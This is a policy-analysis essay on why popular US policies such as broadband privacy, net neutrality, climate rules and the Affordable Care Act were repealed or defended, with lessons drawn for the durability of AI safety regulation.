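The evidence on his second question, about salience, is much less encouraging. SC Magazine reported a survey by the consumer website Comparitech in which 92% objected to providers selling their data without consent, but more than half had not heard of the bill that would allow it. The repeal had not been a major Trump pledge or a headline issue for any Republican candidate for Congress, according to the Benton Institute's *Republicans' rollback of broadband privacy is hideously unpopular*. Both chambers had already voted by the time HuffPost ran its poll.

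Fifteen House Republicans voted against the repeal, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record. Three of them (Mike Coffman, John Faso and Kevin Yoder) lost their seats to Democrats the following year, while Tennessee elected Blackburn to the Senate. Members in marginal seats had the most reason to dissent and were the most likely to lose anyway, so it is hard to infer how the vote affected any one race. But the results gave Republicans no evidence that the repeal had been politically dangerous.

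### The Congressional Review Act

Congress could move so fast because of the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The law requires agencies to report new rules to Congress, which can then cancel a rule by joint resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026). TechFreedom, a think tank that supported the privacy repeal, notes that Congress has 60 legislative days to act and needs only simple majorities and the president's signature. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution. If an agency finishes a rule in the last months of one Congress, the next Congress gets a new chance to cancel it.

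Presidents rarely sign resolutions repealing rules made by their own appointees, so the Congressional Review Act matters most when a new president takes office. Congress had used it successfully once before 2017. In 2017 it did so 16 times, and several of those resolutions repealed environmental rules, according to *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026). Trump had signed another 22 in his second term by 11 December 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*.

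The Act also bars an agency from issuing a new rule "in substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a law allowing it, so a later Democratic FCC could not simply readopt the privacy rule. It remains unsettled how similar a new rule can be. The Congressional Research Service found that two agencies had reissued rules after Congress cancelled the originals, one in 2019 and one in 2021.

The FCC tested the bar on reissuing rejected rules in 2024, when it brought back one piece of its privacy order, the duty to report data breaches, for telecommunications carriers. In August 2025 a divided panel of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the new rule stand. Mayer Brown's *Sixth Circuit Allows Congressional Review Act Challenge* (2025) highlights the court's finding that judges may check whether an agency has respected the bar. The panel then read the bar narrowly, reasoning that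 Congress had rejected the whole 2016 order and the new rule resembled only one part of it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). TechFreedom urged the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the FCC had reissued the old breach rule with slight revisions. The FCC did not bring back the duty to ask customers before selling their browsing data, the part people had told pollsters they cared about.

If the Commerce Department had finished the AI reporting rule it proposed in September 2024 before Biden left office, the new Congress could also have used the Act to cancel it by simple majority. Commerce would then have had trouble issuing a similar rule under a later president, so rushing to finish the rule might have left supporters of reporting worse off than leaving it unfinished.

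### A public campaign that worked

Net neutrality had a far larger following than the privacy rule. In May 2014 the FCC's Democratic chair, Tom Wheeler, proposed rules that would have let broadband providers sell fast lanes on "commercially reasonable" terms. The comedian John Oliver told his television audience to write to the FCC, campaign groups organised their members, and the commission received nearly four million comments. In November President Obama publicly asked for strict rules. The FCC adopted strict rules in February 2015, including a ban on paid fast lanes.

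Internet companies such as Netflix had money at stake and also wanted the rules, and it is impossible to say how much Wheeler moved because of the public comments and how much because of the president. But the public campaign clearly helped turn a weak proposal into a strong rule, and Section 4.2 of Biden's AI order had no such campaign.

The net neutrality rules were vulnerable because they depended on an ambiguous statute. The Communications Act of 1934 distinguishes "telecommunications services", which the FCC can regulate as heavily as telephone lines, from "information services", over which it has little power. To forbid blocking and fast lanes, the FCC had to classify broadband as a telecommunications service. An appeals court accepted that classification in 2016 because of the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. According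 to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), the doctrine also left the FCC free to change its interpretation if it gave adequate reasons.

### The repeal of December 2017

In January 2017, Trump appointed Ajit Pai as chair of the FCC. Pai was a Republican commissioner who had opposed the 2015 order. He proposed moving broadband back into the lightly regulated category and dropping the rules, while requiring providers to disclose any blocking or slowing. A day before the vote, Meyer (2017) wrote in *Americans Of All Stripes Strongly Want the FCC To Maintain Net Neutrality* that repeal was almost certain because Republican nominees dominated the commission.

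The survey behind Meyer's headline is better evidence of what people wanted than most polls on AI. The University of Maryland gave 1,077 registered voters a short briefing and the strongest argument from each side, after experts from both camps had checked the text. 48% found it convincing that the rules stifled innovation and stopped providers from offering cutting-edge speeds. 75% found the argument against repeal convincing, which was that providers could charge customers more, favour big websites over small ones and block competitors. The Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* (2017) reports that 83% opposed repeal at the end, including 75% of Republicans. Its *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* reports that when the survey was repeated after the FCC had voted, 86% were opposed,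 including 82% of Republicans.

In polls on California's SB 1047, whether a majority supported the bill depended on who wrote the question. The 83% majority in the Maryland poll held up after respondents heard the opposing arguments, but the poll doesn't show how many of them would have changed their vote over the issue.

The public comments were a much less useful guide to opinion. The FCC received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that the largest broadband companies had funded. A California college student who opposed repeal apparently submitted 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but three of the campaign's contractors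 agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

The forgeries made it easier to dismiss the genuine comments, but they probably did not change the result. An agency has to respond to the substance of comments but does not have to count them as votes. On 14 December the three Republicans outvoted the two Democrats.

### The attempted rescue

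Democrats then tried to use the Congressional Review Act to overturn the repeal, which was itself an agency rule. On 16 May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel it, with three Republicans joining the Democrats, but Republican leaders in the House never scheduled a vote. A petition to force one gathered about 180 of the 218 signatures it needed. Coffman, who had also voted to keep the privacy rule, was the first Republican to sign. If the House had passed the resolution, it would still have gone to Trump, whose appointee had led the repeal.

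Campaigners warned in 2017 that repeal would hurt Republicans politically, as Gizmodo Australia reported. Republicans lost the House in November 2018, but health care and Trump dominated that campaign. The new Democratic majority passed a bill to restore the rules, but the Republican Senate had not taken it up by October 2019, according to MultiState (2019).

Voters also had little to be angry about by then, because most customers had not felt the loss of the rules. Campaigners had warned that providers might sell access to websites in bundles, like cable channels, but no large provider did. Opponents of net neutrality took this as proof that the rules had been unnecessary. Supporters could answer that providers were behaving well because states had stepped in and more rules might follow.

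### What the states kept

California passed the strongest of the state laws in 2018. Scott Wiener wrote it, six years before he wrote SB 1047. The law forbids blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes, and bans some deals in which a provider exempts favoured services from a data cap. Seven states and Puerto Rico adopted their own policies, according to SHOOTonline.

The Trump administration sued California, and telecom companies also challenged the law in court. They lost because the FCC had carried out its repeal by declaring that it had little authority over broadband. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that an agency that gives up the power to regulate something cannot stop states from regulating it, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Maine passed its own law with bipartisan support in June 2025, according to Slashdot's *Net Neutrality Was Back, Until It Wasn't*.

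In November 2025 the administration turned to funding, adding a condition to grants from the $42 billion broadband programme that Ted Cruz had tried to use against state AI laws. The condition bars states from enforcing net neutrality rules against companies that take the grants, and it can cover those companies' service throughout the state (Keith, 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*). By the end of June 2026, 52 states and territories had signed grant agreements (Roth, 2026, Broadband Breakfast).

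California had $1.42 billion at stake for new connections. In September, 28 organisations wrote to state leaders, including Governor Newsom, to warn that accepting would set a dangerous precedent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband* (2026). Dreid's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* (2026) reported that by early November the state had accepted the money while maintaining that it did not have to stop enforcing its laws. The federal agency replied that California's letter was not part of the contract. UA.News' *California accepts $1.42bn while preserving net neutrality laws* adds that the state will not sign anything with providers until the two sides resolve the disagreement, and that the state may sue.

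State AI laws face the same two threats. Trump's December 2025 order included a funding condition, and the FCC asked whether it should override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, saying the FCC's powers over telecoms did not extend to "decisions made by software". A law journal article, *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws*, considers the FCC highly unlikely to succeed.

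### Restored, then struck down

Biden took office in January 2021, but the FCC had only two Democrats and two Republicans until September 2023. His first choice for the fifth seat, the net neutrality campaigner Gigi Sohn, withdrew after the Senate went more than a year without confirming her. The commission restored the net neutrality rules on 25 April 2024.

Two months later the Supreme Court abolished the Chevron doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges had to decide for themselves what the Communications Act meant. The Sixth Circuit suspended the new rules in August and struck them down on 2 January 2025. It did not consider whether net neutrality was wise or popular. It reasoned that broadband providers offer customers the capability to obtain and use information from others, which matches the Act's definition of an information service.

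Without the delay over the fifth seat, the FCC's rules might have survived *Loper Bright*. The Congressional Research Service notes that specific agency decisions that courts had already upheld under *Chevron* may still be safe from legal challenge, and the FCC might have had such a decision if it had acted in 2021 and won in court by 2023. The commission that Trump appointed in 2025 could still have repealed the rules. After the appeals court ruled against the FCC, its outgoing chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, asked Congress to write net neutrality into law, according to Engadget's *US Court of Appeals rules against effort to restore net neutrality*.

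### Why such large majorities lost

The FCC split three to two along party lines on the privacy rule in 2016 and on net neutrality in 2015, 2017 and 2024, though Republican and Democratic voters barely differed. Public support mostly influenced officials who already leaned towards the rules. It pushed Wheeler further than he had planned to go, kept the issue alive until Democrats regained the FCC, and helped give state legislators a reason to act. It swayed very few Republicans in Washington, because most of the Republican voters who disagreed with them would never have voted for a Democrat over internet regulation.

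Low public attention is probably enough to explain the loss of the privacy rule, since most people did not know that Congress was voting. It explains less about net neutrality, which had protests, famous supporters and millions of comments. Party control decided the 2017 repeal, and judges struck down the restored rules in 2025. Stronger public pressure might have saved net neutrality in the House in 2018, but only with enough votes to override a veto. It could not have changed how the Sixth Circuit read the statute. A clear law from Congress could have settled the question for the court, but supporters of net neutrality never had the president, the House and a filibuster-proof Senate majority on their side at the same time.

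In some ways the comparison makes the prospects for AI safety look too good. Large internet companies had a commercial interest in net neutrality, whereas AI safety rules would bind the richest AI companies. Far more people also understand what a slow website is than know what a red-team test is for.

Other differences favor AI safety policy. By 2017, leaders of the two parties had been fighting over net neutrality for about a decade, while positions on AI were still flexible enough in 2025 for Republicans to help defeat the ban on state AI laws. Courts played no part in the loss of Biden's AI order or the renaming of the institutes. *Loper Bright* would become a problem only if an agency tried to regulate AI under an old statute, as Commerce planned to do with the Defense Production Act. Net neutrality never had a disaster that made people vote on it, but a serious AI accident could quickly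 make AI safety a voting issue.

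## Environmental policies reversed despite public support, and some that were defended

American environmental policy has had its disasters, and it has also had organised defenders for more than fifty years. UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues* put the combined membership of the ten leading groups at almost 7.8 million in the early 1990s, counting people once for each group they belonged to. These groups employ lawyers, publish scorecards of how legislators vote and spend money at elections. For years, Yale University's national surveys have found that more than seven in ten adults support regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, and about as many support tax rebates for solar panels and efficient cars. AI safety had nothing like this in 2025. But organised public support is not always enough to protect a policy, since Trump reversed much of American climate policy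 despite it.

### Leaving the Paris agreement twice

Under the Paris agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and report on their progress. Barack Obama brought the United States into it in 2016 on his own authority, without asking the Senate for the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs, which he had no chance of getting. His successor could therefore withdraw without asking the Senate.

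Trump had campaigned on leaving the Paris Agreement, as *Resilience of environmental policy amidst the rise of conservative populism* recounts, and he announced the withdrawal on 1 June 2017. In a Washington Post-ABC News poll taken over the next few days, 59% of Americans opposed the withdrawal and 28% supported it, but Republicans supported it by 67% to 25%. Most Republican voters agreed with Trump on Paris, whereas most disagreed with the officials who repealed the net neutrality rules. Many of the people who opposed the Paris withdrawal would never have voted for him.

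The Paris Agreement's exit terms slowed Trump down more than the opposition did. A country could not give notice of withdrawal until the agreement had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year to leave. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was back in the agreement 107 days after leaving.

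On 20 January 2025, the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump also signed an order to withdraw from the Paris Agreement for a second time. This withdrawal required only a one-year wait and took effect on 27 January 2026. An AP-NORC poll from January 2025 found that about half of adults opposed leaving and about two in ten supported it.

In January 2026, Trump also announced that the United States would leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved and which the Paris agreement was adopted under. The Constitution does not say who may end a treaty, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question, so Senate approval in 2016 might have protected the Paris agreement less than its supporters would have hoped.

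### Tax credits in Republican districts

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for wind and solar power, batteries, electric cars and the factories that make them. By most counts, well over half of the manufacturing investment that companies announced after it passed went to districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans, including some from those districts, publicly asked their leaders to protect the credits, and four Republican senators made a similar request in April. The party's House majority was so small that 21 members could have stopped any bill that Democrats also opposed.

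Almost all of the 21 then voted for the budget bill that ended many of the credits. Trump signed it on 4 July 2025. Buyers of new electric cars lost a credit of up to $7,500 after 30 September, and homeowners lost their credits for insulation and rooftop solar panels at the end of the year. To qualify for their credits, wind and solar developers had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or have their projects running by the end of 2027. Nuclear power, geothermal energy, battery storage and carbon capture, which had more Republican supporters, fared better.

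The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from this same bill on the day it voted to end the credits. The credits appeared to have stronger defenders, including trade associations and companies with factories and employees. However, ending them saved the government several hundred billion dollars over ten years, which Republicans needed to help pay for tax cuts. The AI ban saved no money, so party leaders could drop it more easily. Trump had also campaigned against the credits, but he stayed neutral on the AI ban. The 21 signatories had only written a letter, whereas insisting on the credits would have meant threatening Trump's main bill of the year.

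The credits didn't matter much to ordinary voters either. Surveys repeatedly found that most people had heard little or nothing about the 2022 law, and a half-built factory has few workers who might write to Congress.

The defenders won some time. The House version would have required wind and solar developers to start construction within 60 days. Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst of Iowa, a state that gets most of its electricity from wind, worked with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska to extend that to a year. The Senate also dropped a proposed tax on wind and solar projects with Chinese components. The three senators, whose votes the leaders could not take for granted, got more than 21 representatives whose votes were safe.

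### The endangerment finding

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit vehicle pollution that endangers public health or welfare. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Act. In 2009 EPA concluded that six of these gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" obliged the agency to regulate emissions from cars and trucks. Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* describes how EPA also relied on it in rules for aircraft and for oil and gas wells.

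EPA proposed rescinding the endangerment finding on 1 August 2025 and published the final rule on 18 February 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The rule also repealed every greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles. In the *Final Rule*, EPA claims savings of more than $1.3 trillion and calls it the largest deregulatory action in the country's history. The rule took effect on 20 April, Chemnick (2026) reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*.

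EPA argued that the Act gives it no authority over pollutants without immediate local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that limiting them is costly and futile. Its proposal had also argued that climate science was too uncertain, and had cited a report by five outside scientists recruited by the Energy Department. Two environmental groups sued over how the department had set up the panel, and in January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership. EPA's final case was mainly legal and no longer relied on the report. The lawsuit probably helped push EPA to narrow its argument, but it did not stop the repeal.

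On the day EPA published the repeal, 17 health and environmental organisations challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. A month later, 24 states, ten cities and five counties sued together, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). An electric-vehicle trade association also sued, as did a group of young people, who asked the judges to suspend the repeal while the case continued. The judges refused on 5 October (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026), so the repeal stayed in force that autumn, with the main challenge undecided.

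Most of the challengers seem to have been in no hurry. In July they asked the court to pause the case for 30 days to make EPA redo its futility analysis, which they said it had changed after public comment closed. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, dismisses that reason as trivial and accuses them of stalling. He is a committed opponent of the finding, but the challengers had a plausible motive for delay. If the Supreme Court agrees that the Act gives EPA no such authority, no later president can restore the finding without Congress. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* notes that none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, while three of the four dissenters are.

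Industry lobbying is a weaker explanation for this repeal than it might seem. Nilsen (2026) reports in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* that the American Petroleum Institute and other large industry groups had not fought to repeal the finding. They feared that repeal would bring differing state laws and many lawsuits, because federal regulation had shielded them from some claims for climate damage. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor and former Obama adviser, told Nilsen that industry's "sweet spot" was probably "a weak EPA with weak regulation".

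Trump left the finding in place throughout his first term. At the start of his second, public opinion on regulating carbon dioxide had not changed much and his party again controlled both chambers of Congress, but the Supreme Court had changed a great deal. A sixth conservative justice joined in 2020. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic and political importance, and in *Loper Bright* it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the law. EPA cited both rulings. Trump also had better-prepared officials the second time, but the comparison suggests that earlier courts had protected the finding more than public opinion had.

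On 14 September 2026 EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of its carbon limits for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. The final rule rests mainly on cost and feasibility, according to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), and it leaves some standards for new plants in force. EPA had issued its first carbon rule for existing plants in 2015 and replaced it in 2019 and again in 2024. Each change of party in the White House since 2015 has produced a new rule, so power companies have had to plan plants with forty-year lifespans under rules that change about every four years.

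Courts protected some policies. In August 2026 the full appeals court in Washington kept in place an order that stops the administration from freezing $20 billion in clean-energy grants, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*. The recipients had been promised specific sums and could sue for them, unlike people who had only approved of Biden's AI order. Goldberg (2026), in *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*, reported in October that the administration was appealing another ruling, which had stopped EPA from letting Congress repeal California's permissions to set stricter vehicle standards.

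### Which reversals were quick

| Policy | What it rested on | Who reversed it | Time from announcement to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris agreement, first exit | The president's acceptance | The president | 41 months |
| Paris agreement, second exit | The president's acceptance | The president | 12 months |
| Clean-energy tax credits | Statute | Congress and the president | Under 8 weeks to become law; the first credits ended that September |
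| Endangerment finding | Agency finding under a statute | EPA, by formal rule | Under 9 months, with a court challenge pending |

The tax credits had the strongest legal form but were reversed fastest. Democrats had passed them without any Republican votes, through the budget procedure that avoids a filibuster, and Republicans used the same procedure to end them. A law on testing AI models would not normally qualify for that procedure, so passing or repealing it would take 60 votes in the Senate, more than the tax credits needed for either.

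### The defence of the EPA, 1981 to 1983

Ronald Reagan made an earlier and broader attempt to weaken the EPA. In 1981 he appointed Anne Gorsuch, a former Colorado legislator, to run it. He gave the Interior Department, which manages federal land, to James Watt, a lawyer who had spent years fighting conservation rules. The Milbank Memorial Fund says Gorsuch and her counterpart at the workplace-safety agency led "agencies they appeared to despise". Both agencies approached the chemical industry about developing voluntary standards that the government could adopt. Gorsuch cut the EPA's budget by more than a fifth in less than two years and sharply reduced the number of cases against polluters.

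Very little of this required new legislation. A bill to relax the Clean Air Act stalled in a House committee in 1982, and the main environmental statutes stayed as they were. But statutes are weak protection when the person responsible for enforcing them doesn't much want to, as was the case here.

Environmental groups grew quickly in response. High Country News, which covers the American West, wrote of "unprecedented growth" after Reagan's election. The Nation's *Environmentalism Turns 16* credits Watt's hostility to conservation with raising many groups' membership, in some cases by 90%. The Sierra Club added 52,000 members during the 1970s. It grew from 165,000 members in 1980 to 650,000 in 1991, according to UC Santa Barbara, though that period runs well past the Gorsuch years.

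The groups spent much of the new money on lawyers. The Environmental Defense Fund filed three times as many lawsuits in the second half of 1981 as in the whole preceding year, according to the Heritage Foundation's report *The Environmental Complex* (1982). Heritage, a conservative think tank, wanted the groups to fail, so it had no obvious reason to flatter them.

The attack therefore created much of this constituency, and some supporters left when the danger seemed to have passed. The Nation found the groups under some financial strain once Watt had gone. High Country News' *Some groups hot some not* reports that the Wilderness Society's membership fell from 404,000 in 1990 to 300,000 in 1993, and cites The Economist's view that one cause was the lack of a clear enemy in the White House. Advocates for a testing institute also lack a clear enemy to name in fundraising letters when a new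 minister renames the institute while praising its work.

Mass membership alone did not force anyone out of office. In October 1981 the Sierra Club brought Congress a petition calling for Watt's dismissal. It had about a million signatures, more than 15 times as many as the main petition against the ban on state AI laws. Watt stayed for two more years, and resigned over a crude joke about the members of an advisory commission.

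A dispute over documents forced Gorsuch out of office. In 1982 House committees suspected EPA of treating leniently companies that owed money to Superfund, the new federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. They also heard allegations that she had delayed a grant for the Stringfellow Acid Pits, a dump in California, to avoid helping a Democrat running for the Senate. The committees demanded the files, and Reagan ordered her to withhold them.

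On 16 December the House voted 259 to 105 to hold Gorsuch in contempt, with dozens of Republicans in favour. The Justice Department sued to block the citation, but a judge dismissed the case in February 1983. Within days, Reagan fired Rita Lavelle, who ran Superfund, and a jury later convicted her of perjury. Gorsuch resigned on 9 March as the White House gave up the remaining documents, and about 20 other senior officials lost their jobs too. Reagan chose William Ruckelshaus, EPA's first head under Richard Nixon, to replace Gorsuch, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously.

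Polls moved in the EPA's favour over these two years. In September 1981, 45% of Americans told CBS and the New York Times that environmental standards could not be too high, whatever they cost. By April 1983, 58% said so. But hardly anyone named the environment when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem, because unemployment was around 10%. The defence of the EPA therefore succeeded when the environment was not much more salient to the public than AI safety was in 2025, which counts against the view that a policy is safe only when many people base their votes on it.

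Because Congress distrusted EPA, in 1984 it gave the agency dozens of deadlines for regulating hazardous waste. If EPA missed certain deadlines, strict bans on dumping would take effect automatically, so an administrator who disliked the law could no longer weaken it by doing nothing. A statute for CAISI would need a similar provision to prevent another halt to its public reports.

### Why the defence worked then and mostly failed later

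In 1983 a Republican could defend the EPA without breaking with the party. Both parties had passed the main environmental laws, and one of Gorsuch's critics, the Vermont Republican Robert Stafford, chaired the Senate's environment committee. *Seeds of Dissensus* describes how those laws became "fair game" once Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994. In *History of US Presidential Assaults on Modern Environmental Health Protection*, Fredrickson, Sellers and colleagues (2018) compared Reagan's attack with those of George W. Bush and Trump. They expected Trump's to do more lasting damage because the Republican Party had moved right, the environment had become a partisan issue, and industry and wealthy donors had gained influence. Environmental groups had far more members in 2018 than in 1981, but fewer of them mattered to Republican politicians.

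Democrats controlled the House in 1982, so their committees could issue subpoenas. EDGI's *Paving the Way for Trump*, written in 2018 about the scandals around Trump's first EPA administrator, Scott Pruitt, judged Congress less willing to investigate the agency than it had been under Reagan. That was true while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won the House that November and held hearings for two years, but they could not stop EPA from replacing Obama's power-plant rule in 2019 or weakening his car standards in 2020. Committees can expose misconduct and embarrass officials, but they cannot veto a rule. They are better at dealing with hidden conduct, such as the private instruction to CAISI to stop publishing, and Democrats will have the power to demand the files on that instruction from January 2027.

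A scandal can force out an official, but the president decides whether the policy changes too. Pruitt resigned in July 2018 over his travel spending, his security costs and a cheap room rented from a lobbyist's wife. His deputy, Andrew Wheeler, took over and continued the same programme. Gorsuch's scandal was about the policy itself, since the public had reason to suspect that EPA was leaving poison in the ground as a favour to polluters. Reagan also had an election coming and wanted the subject to go away, so he appointed someone whom environmentalists trusted.

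The courts helped both sides in both periods. They cleared the way for the Gorsuch inquiry in 1983, and they have protected the clean-energy grants. But in 1981 Gorsuch's EPA issued a rule that let a factory add a polluting unit without a strict review if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group sued and won in the appeals court. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the rule in 1984, after the campaign that removed Gorsuch. That case, *Chevron*, was the source of the doctrine of judicial deference to agencies.

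## What research on repealed policies finds

Famous fights, such as those over net neutrality and the EPA, can mislead because few people write about policies that survived quietly or ended without a struggle. Some political scientists have therefore tracked thousands of orders and programmes to see which ones last. Others have studied why some policies gain defenders and how often governments do what majorities want. Almost all of this work is American and none of it concerns AI, so it offers only a rough estimate of how likely the measures reversed in 2025 were to last.

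### Which orders and programmes last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis to estimate the chance that an order still in force would be revoked in a given period, based on the order's characteristics and the political conditions at the time. Presidents were more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagreed with ideologically. Orders lasted longer if they dealt with foreign policy, drew on authority from a statute, or came from a president who faced an opposing Congress. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 mostly obsolete orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in the data, and the main results are weaker when these are excluded.

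*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that builds on this work, covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them, about a third, and substantially amended another 330. An order's average chance of being revoked in any one year was 1.1%. The odds of revocation were 86% lower when the president faced a Congress of the other party, and 83% lower when 46% of the public disapproved of the president than when 28% did. Public disapproval seemed to restrain presidents, but it was disapproval of the president, which may have little to do with the order in question.

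The manuscript also tests issue salience, using Gallup's question on the country's most important problem. Greater public concern about an order's subject made no statistically significant difference to whether a president revoked it. This doesn't support the idea that salience alone protects an order, but the test is crude. It matches each order to a broad policy area, so it would miss a small group attached to one particular order. Orders that attracted attention when issued were, if anything, more likely to be changed later, as were long orders.

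These measures gave mixed predictions for Biden's AI order. He signed it while Republicans held the House, which should have made it slightly less likely to be revoked. It relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, but that law dates from 1950, and the manuscript counts only laws passed in the year before an order. The order was also long and widely reported, and by January 2025 it faced an ideologically distant president whose party controlled Congress. Trump's unpopularity should have made him less likely to revoke it, but he had already done so by Gallup's first poll of his second term, in which about 48% of Americans disapproved of him. The pattern had held on average until 2013 but was a poor guide to Trump.

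Federal programmes are less permanent than people tend to assume. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. Congress was more likely to end a programme if the party balance had shifted since the programme was created. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised the study's main figure as a 4% to 5% chance, in each of the first ten years, that a programme would end or change into something else. That compounds to a 34% to 40% chance over the decade.

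The figure covers mostly spending programmes, and a change of form may be a harmless merger, so the figure does not transfer directly to a testing institute. But the British and American institutes were both less than two years old when their governments renamed them. Even with a statute, they would have been in the riskiest part of a programme's life.

### How a policy acquires defenders

Policy feedback is the process by which a policy in force creates supporters or opponents, who then shape its future. Campbell traces the idea to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of American tariffs. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) set out the version most researchers now use. In Pierson's account, a policy can give people resources and a reason to act politically, as a pension does. It can also give them information and cues about what the government is doing and whose side it is on.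 Pierson was reviewing other people's research, which he considered mostly anecdotal, and he offered hypotheses more than measurements.

In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell used decades of surveys to study how Social Security, the federal pension, affected political participation. As the pension grew more generous, older Americans became the most politically active age group. It gave them an income, the freedom to retire and a strong interest in what Congress did. Richer people usually take part in politics more than poorer people, but on Social Security the poorer pensioners, who depended on it most, were more active than the richer ones. Many pensioners wrote to officials when Reagan's administration proposed cuts in the early 1980s. The surveys cannot fully separate the pension's effect from other changes in older people's lives over those decades, but the pattern among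 poorer pensioners is hard to explain without the pension.

Politicians can plan for this effect. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older people would mobilise to protect Medicare, their public health insurance, once they had it. They did, and this protected the programme, but it did not lead to cover for other groups, although some of its sponsors had hoped it would.

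An executive order can also build support that protects it from repeal. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a mathematical model of presidents and interest groups, describes how a group too weak to get a law through Congress might rely on a friendly president. The president's order strengthens the group and softens the opposition, which makes repeal less attractive to the next president. Whether this works depends on how powerful the groups on each side are. Section 4.2 of Biden's AI order was badly designed for this purpose. It required companies to report information to officials, but gave nobody outside government money or a legal right. Requiring companies to hire outside auditors would at least have given auditing firms a reason to defend it.

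Many policies also appear to last without any defenders. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* summarises a study of more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly passed or rejected in referendums. Because the votes were close, the policies that passed should have resembled those that failed in most other respects. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force decades later by more than 40 percentage points. The author found no sign that voters had come to like the policies more or that the policies had generated their own support. The best explanation was that people stopped thinking about the subject after the vote.

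When the public isn't paying attention, policies that take effort to change stay in place. Undoing a state law takes a legislative majority or another referendum, so the law is safer once the public loses interest. Biden's executive order on AI lacked this protection because the next president could revoke it alone.

### The Affordable Care Act in 2017

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, or Obamacare, shows how feedback can save a policy that was likely to be repealed by most of the usual predictors. No Republican in Congress voted for the final bill. Anger about it helped Republicans win the House that November, and for most of the next six years more Americans disliked the law than liked it. In January 2017 Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and nearly all of them had promised to repeal it.

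By then the main benefits had been in force for three years. The law subsidised private insurance and paid most of the cost for states that opened Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more adults. About 20 million people had gained cover, and many knew which law had provided it. Hospitals had fewer patients who could not pay. Thirty-one states, including several with Republican governors, had accepted the Medicaid money and would have faced large budget shortfalls if it stopped.

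Congress's budget office then estimated that the House's bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. Constituents with cancer or a disabled child confronted their representatives at public meetings, and police arrested disabled protesters outside the Senate majority leader's office. Associations of doctors, hospitals and retired people opposed the repeal bills, as did John Kasich, the Republican governor of Ohio. Many people seem to have valued the law more once they might lose it. Gallup found that approval rose from 42% just after the 2016 election to 55% the following April.

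The House still passed its bill, 217 to 213. In the Senate, two broader repeal proposals failed. Republican leaders then put forward a minimal version, which lost 49 to 51 on 28 July. Three Republicans, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain, voted against it. Murkowski's state, Alaska, had expanded Medicaid and had some of the highest insurance costs in the country. McCain mainly complained that his leaders were rushing the bill through without hearings or Democratic support. He might have voted the same way without the protests, and his vote was decisive. The constituency made repeal difficult enough to fail by one vote, a smaller effect than it is usually thought to have had.

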